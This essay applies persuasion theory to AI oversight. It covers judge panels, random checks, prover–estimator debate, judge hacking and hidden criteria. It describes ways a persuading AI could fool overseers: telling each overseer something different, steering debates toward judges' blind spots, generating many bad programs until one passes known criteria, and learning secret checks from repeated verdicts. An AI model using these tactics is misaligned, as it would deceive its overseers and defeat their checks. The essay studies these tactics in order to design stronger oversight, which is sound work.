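If the defendant is guilty, all three reports are "guilty". If the defendant is innocent, the prosecutor sometimes sends a false "guilty" report to two randomly chosen judges, because two votes are enough to convict. Each judge will tolerate up to 30 false reports per 100 cases, as before. That allows 90 false reports across the panel, and each wrongful conviction requires two, so the prosecutor can obtain wrongful convictions in 45 of the 70 innocent cases, or 9/14 of them. The panel therefore convicts in 0.3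 + 0.7 × 9/14 = 75% of all cases.

| Judges | Votes needed | Convictions per 100 cases | Right verdicts per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60 | 70 |
| 3 | 2 | 75 | 55 |
| 5 | 3 | 80 | 50 |
| 9 | 5 | 84 | 46 |

Larger panels do worse because the prosecutor can spread his false reports more thinly. If the judges had independent clues instead, a majority of nine would be much more reliable than one person.

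Requiring a unanimous vote brings convictions back down to 60%, because the prosecutor must then use up a false report to every judge for each wrongful conviction. Showing all the judges a single report has the same effect. The judges could also compare their private reports before voting. The reports here disagree only when the defendant is innocent, so any disagreement would expose the false ones. The prosecutor would then have to send every judge the same report, and convictions would again be 60%.

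Economists who study private persuasion of voters often assume that voters reason more shrewdly than these judges. A shrewd judge considers when her vote would change the outcome. That happens only when the other two judges disagree, which here means the defendant is innocent, so she would acquit. But a prosecutor who expects this reasoning can exploit it. He could send "guilty" to all three judges in every innocent case and in most guilty ones, and leave out one random judge in the remaining guilty cases. The vote of a judge who receives a "guilty" report can then change the outcome only when the defendant is guilty. Each shrewd judge who receives one therefore votes to convict, and the panel convicts every defendant. Even judges who reason carefully about each other's votes still need to see what the others were told.

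Keeping judges apart prevents conformity, but it also lets a persuader tell each judge something different. An AI system that chats separately with three overseers could stress cost to one, safety to another and deadlines to the third. The overseers can still write their first answers privately, as long as they all work from one record and later compare everything the system told them. Someone with no stake in the answer needs to keep that record, because its keeper could falsify it as easily as a Delphi facilitator can falsify feedback.

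A shared record doesn't bring the conviction rate below 60%, because the prosecutor still controls the investigation. To bring it lower, the judges need some control over what they learn.

### Choosing which claim to check

In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) consider a listener who can check only one of two facts. For example, a job applicant describes his performance in two earlier jobs, and the employer has time to interview only one of his former bosses. The applicant wants the job whether or not he deserves it, and he knows the rule the employer will follow. The best rule is the one that leads to the fewest wrong decisions.

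Say the employer wants someone who did well in both jobs. An applicant who did well in only one can claim to have done well in both, and a check on that job will support his claim. If the employer always calls the first boss, she hires everyone who did well only in the first job. If she tosses a coin to decide which boss to call, she hires half of those who did well in only one job, whichever job it was. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that under any rule, the chances of a wrong decision for the fully qualified applicant and the two half-qualified ones add up to at least one.

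They also prove that the best rule never needs any randomness beyond a fair coin. Whether it needs the coin at all depends on what the listener wants to know:

- In one example, each fact is a score between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the listener should accept if the two scores add up to at least 1. Checking one score at random leads to a wrong decision in 25% of cases. Asking the speaker to prove that either score is at least 2/3 reduces this to about 17%, and no rule does better.
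- In another example, a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one of them. Hearing one witness shows nothing by itself. With three equally likely versions of events, the best fixed rule is wrong in 22% of cases, and a random check is wrong in 17%.

With two facts and one check, the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time. If a share *d* of requests deserve acceptance, rejecting everything is wrong in a share *d* of cases. A random check is wrong only on requests that deserve rejection, and on at most half of those, so its share of errors is at most (1 − *d*)/2. The smaller of *d* and (1 − *d*)/2 is at most 1/3, and equals 1/3 when *d* is 1/3.

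A listener can therefore announce her rule openly and still be protected, as long as the speaker doesn't know how the coin will land. The protection weakens when there are many claims. If an AI system makes 40 claims and one is false, a reviewer who checks eight at random has a 20% chance of finding it.

Penalties would make each check a stronger deterrent. Glazer and Rubinstein's listener can only punish a liar by refusing the request. If a system caught lying lost more than four times what it gained from a successful lie, a 20% chance of discovery would make lying a net loss on average. People seem inclined to apply such penalties. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges usually ruled strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to.

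Neither random checks nor penalties would stop the prosecutor, however, because every claim he makes is true.

### Why lying could be harder than refuting

In a debate, a second AI system has an incentive to find what the first one hid. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives an example in which one AI system submits a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step to show that it doesn't. The reviewer objects to one step, which relies on a library of existing code, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can now settle the dispute by checking which version the company runs, without understanding the rest of the program.

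The main reason to think that lying is harder than refuting is that a false conclusion needs at least one false step, and the critic has to find only one. If an argument has 1,024 steps and the critic can say each time which half contains the error, ten rounds of halving leave a single step for the human to judge. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, introduced a mathematical framework for studying when this advantage exists.

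The advantage disappears if the critic can't find the error. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe tests with human debaters and judges in which a dishonest debater could often make an argument whose fatal flaw was very hard to find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and they had no solution to it. In the example with 1,024 steps, the critic may know that the conclusion is false but not know where the argument goes wrong. A critic who guessed which half contained the error in each of ten rounds would reach the false step only once in 1,024 attempts, on average. The judge can't take the critic's word that an error exists, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument.

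One solution is to make the first debater write out its full argument in steps a person can check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this version may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors propose changing what the critic has to do. In their protocol, one AI system is the prover and the other is the estimator:

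1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each of these a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one smaller claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The two systems repeat the process on that claim until they reach a question simple enough for a person to judge.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. If the prover has hidden an error so well that neither system can locate it, the estimator can give low probabilities to many of the smaller claims. The prover then has to show that one of those probabilities is wrong, which it can't do reliably without being able to locate the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using computation comparable to the prover's.

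The protocol can also make an honest prover lose. If an argument needs all 20 of its steps to be right, and each is independently 99% likely to be right, the argument holds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If the estimator puts each step at 95% instead, the figure drops to 36%. The prover would have to show that 95% is too low, which may be hard if neither system can tell the two figures apart. The proof that an honest prover wins therefore requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion stays the same when these probabilities change slightly.

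A prover can make an argument more stable by giving many separate pieces of evidence. If 21 independent tests each point to the right answer at least 95% of the time, most of them will almost certainly be right, whether the exact figure is 95% or 99%. But this works only if the tests are independent, which the protocol doesn't check. If all 21 share one mistaken assumption, the extra tests make the argument longer without adding evidence, much as when a persuader puts the same fact in several rows of a matrix of hypotheses. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that work by AI systems with shared training may be more correlated than comparable work by people.

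Under this result, the overseer's main difficulty is establishing that the tests are independent, rather than finding a hidden flaw. That may be easier, because an overseer can ask where each test came from without understanding the program. But the result is theoretical, and it assumes that the person judging the final, simple question gets it right.

### Steering towards a judge's mistakes

People make systematic errors even on simple questions, and a persuader can look for them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, assumes that judges are wrong on a small share of questions and that nobody knows which ones. If judges are wrong on 1% of the questions people normally get, their error rate in debates could be much higher, because debaters decide which questions a judge sees. A skilled dishonest debater could lead every debate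 to a question from that 1%, and the judge would then be wrong every time.

The post suggests letting the critic replace some of the judge's answers with its own. The critic must choose them by a rule that covers no more than a fixed share of questions, here 1%. If the judge's errors make up less than that, the critic can correct all of them. The first debater then wins only if its argument still holds after the critic has replaced the answers it most depends on. A claim with three separate lines of support might survive, but one that depends on a single odd question would not.

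A reader of the post commented that all the questions about one particular program may make up far less than 1% of the questions that people could face. The critic could then strike out every answer that matters to the case, and an honest debater would lose. It is also hard to choose the permitted share when the hard questions have no answer key. One respondent suggested having large teams of experts check a sample of the answers, or raising the share until the system can no longer do useful work and then lowering it slightly. The respondent conceded that the second method sets the limit by what is practical, not by what is safe.

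Judge hacking means winning by exploiting a judge's errors instead of being right. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, reports that AI models trained to win another model's approval do learn to exploit that model.

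An invented example shows what diversity can and can't do. Three judges each have blind spots covering 10% of questions.

- If all three have the same blind spots, a majority vote is wrong on 10% of questions, just like a single judge.
- If their blind spots are independent, at least two of them are wrong on 2.8% of questions.
- If their blind spots never overlap, the majority is always right.

Nine judges with independent blind spots would bring the figure below 0.1%, an excellent result against a persuader that doesn't choose the question. If the persuader does choose it, the panel is safe only if the persuader can't find or reach the questions that remain. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments measured average performance, whereas Voudouris and colleagues consider the worst case crucial.

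Diversity may also be hard to get from AI judges. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every three-judge combination of five small language models. The best jury was right only slightly more often than the best single judge (89.61% versus 89.55%), because the strongest models mostly made the same mistakes. This fits Carro and colleagues' finding that panels of copies of one model tended to keep their shared errors.

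### Known criteria and undisclosed checks

Fixing the criteria in advance prevents a persuader from changing them, but it also lets the persuader look for bad work that meets them. For example, a list of criteria might pass every good program and 2% of bad ones. An AI system that can't solve a task properly could write 50 different bad programs, test each against the list, and show the reviewer only one that passes. If the programs pass or fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

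Hiding the criteria would stop the system from testing its programs in advance, leaving it one attempt with a 2% chance of success. But if the system can resubmit after each rejection, it learns something from every verdict, and its chance of success is back at 64% after 50 attempts. Past verdicts can help a persuader in other ways. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know how many defendants are guilty and has to work it out from the court's conviction rate.

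In the court example, a little secrecy about the standard of proof can greatly reduce wrongful convictions. The judge might require 50% certainty in some cases and 75% in others, without telling the prosecutor which standard applies. An investigation designed for the lower standard gets 60 convictions per 100 cases when that standard applies and none when the higher one does. An investigation designed for the higher standard gets 40 convictions either way. If the judge uses the higher standard in more than a third of cases, the prosecutor gets more convictions by always designing for it. Wrongful convictions then fall from 30 per 100 cases to 10.

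The persuader might first try to find out the judge's standard. In *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, Kolotilin, Li and colleagues prove for a class of models that a persuader gains nothing by asking the judge about her private information and adapting the evidence to her reply. In these models the judge answers strategically, but an overseer chatting with an AI system may simply mention what worries her.

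The drawback of secret criteria is that an honest system can't aim for them. Teachers solve the same problem with exams by announcing the syllabus and keeping the questions secret. An overseer could likewise announce that a payments program must handle refunds correctly, without saying which refunds she will try. She should also keep a few checks that never influence a verdict. The persuader can't learn these from past decisions, so the panel can use them to test whether its approvals still indicate correct work. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a hidden check showed that accuracy had stayed at 20% while a model judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%.

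### Changing the judges

Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect strong optimization to find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. This is a reason to change the judges as well as the checks. A persuader who knows the three judges can pick whichever argument works on them. The judges could instead be drawn at random from a larger pool after the persuader has submitted its argument. If its best argument fools 30% of the pool, it will fool a majority of the three judges only about 22% of the time.

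This helps only to the extent that the judges differ. Newly drawn judges may also be less experienced, and a persuader that meets enough panels can learn about the whole pool.

Some experimental evidence supports changing what a judge sees without changing the judge. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a single AI adviser misled a fixed model judge more often as the adviser became more capable, while debate stayed reliable. But debate did barely better than averaging the same judge's verdicts over random partial views of the image. The task was simple, so these results may not apply to long arguments. Still, showing reviewers random parts of a case takes little enough effort that a panel could try it before setting up a debate.

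### Letting judges run their own tests

The prosecutor's power came from controlling the investigation, so the obvious remedy is to let the judge investigate too. Suppose she has a test that never clears a guilty defendant but clears half of the innocent ones. If the prosecutor doesn't know about the test, he obtains 30 false "guilty" results as before. Her test exposes 15 of them, so she reaches the right verdict in 85 cases out of 100.

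If he does know about her test, he can loosen his investigation so that 60 innocent defendants get the result "guilty". The test clears 30 of them and she convicts the other 30, so she is no better off than without it.

| The judge's own test | Right verdicts if the prosecutor doesn't know about it | Right verdicts if he does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 70 |
| Clears 50% of innocent defendants | 85 | 70 |
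| Clears 80% of innocent defendants | 94 | 86 |

A test the prosecutor knows about improves the judge's verdicts only if it clears more than 4/7 (about 57%) of innocent defendants. If it clears fewer, the prosecutor can offset it completely by adding other innocent people to those convicted, but above that point he runs out of innocent people to add.

An overseer who occasionally runs the same kind of shallow test herself may therefore gain very little against a persuader that has adapted to it. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* even warns that a limited ability to check claims can make debate less reliable. She would do better to run fewer, deeper tests and choose them after the AI system has submitted its work.
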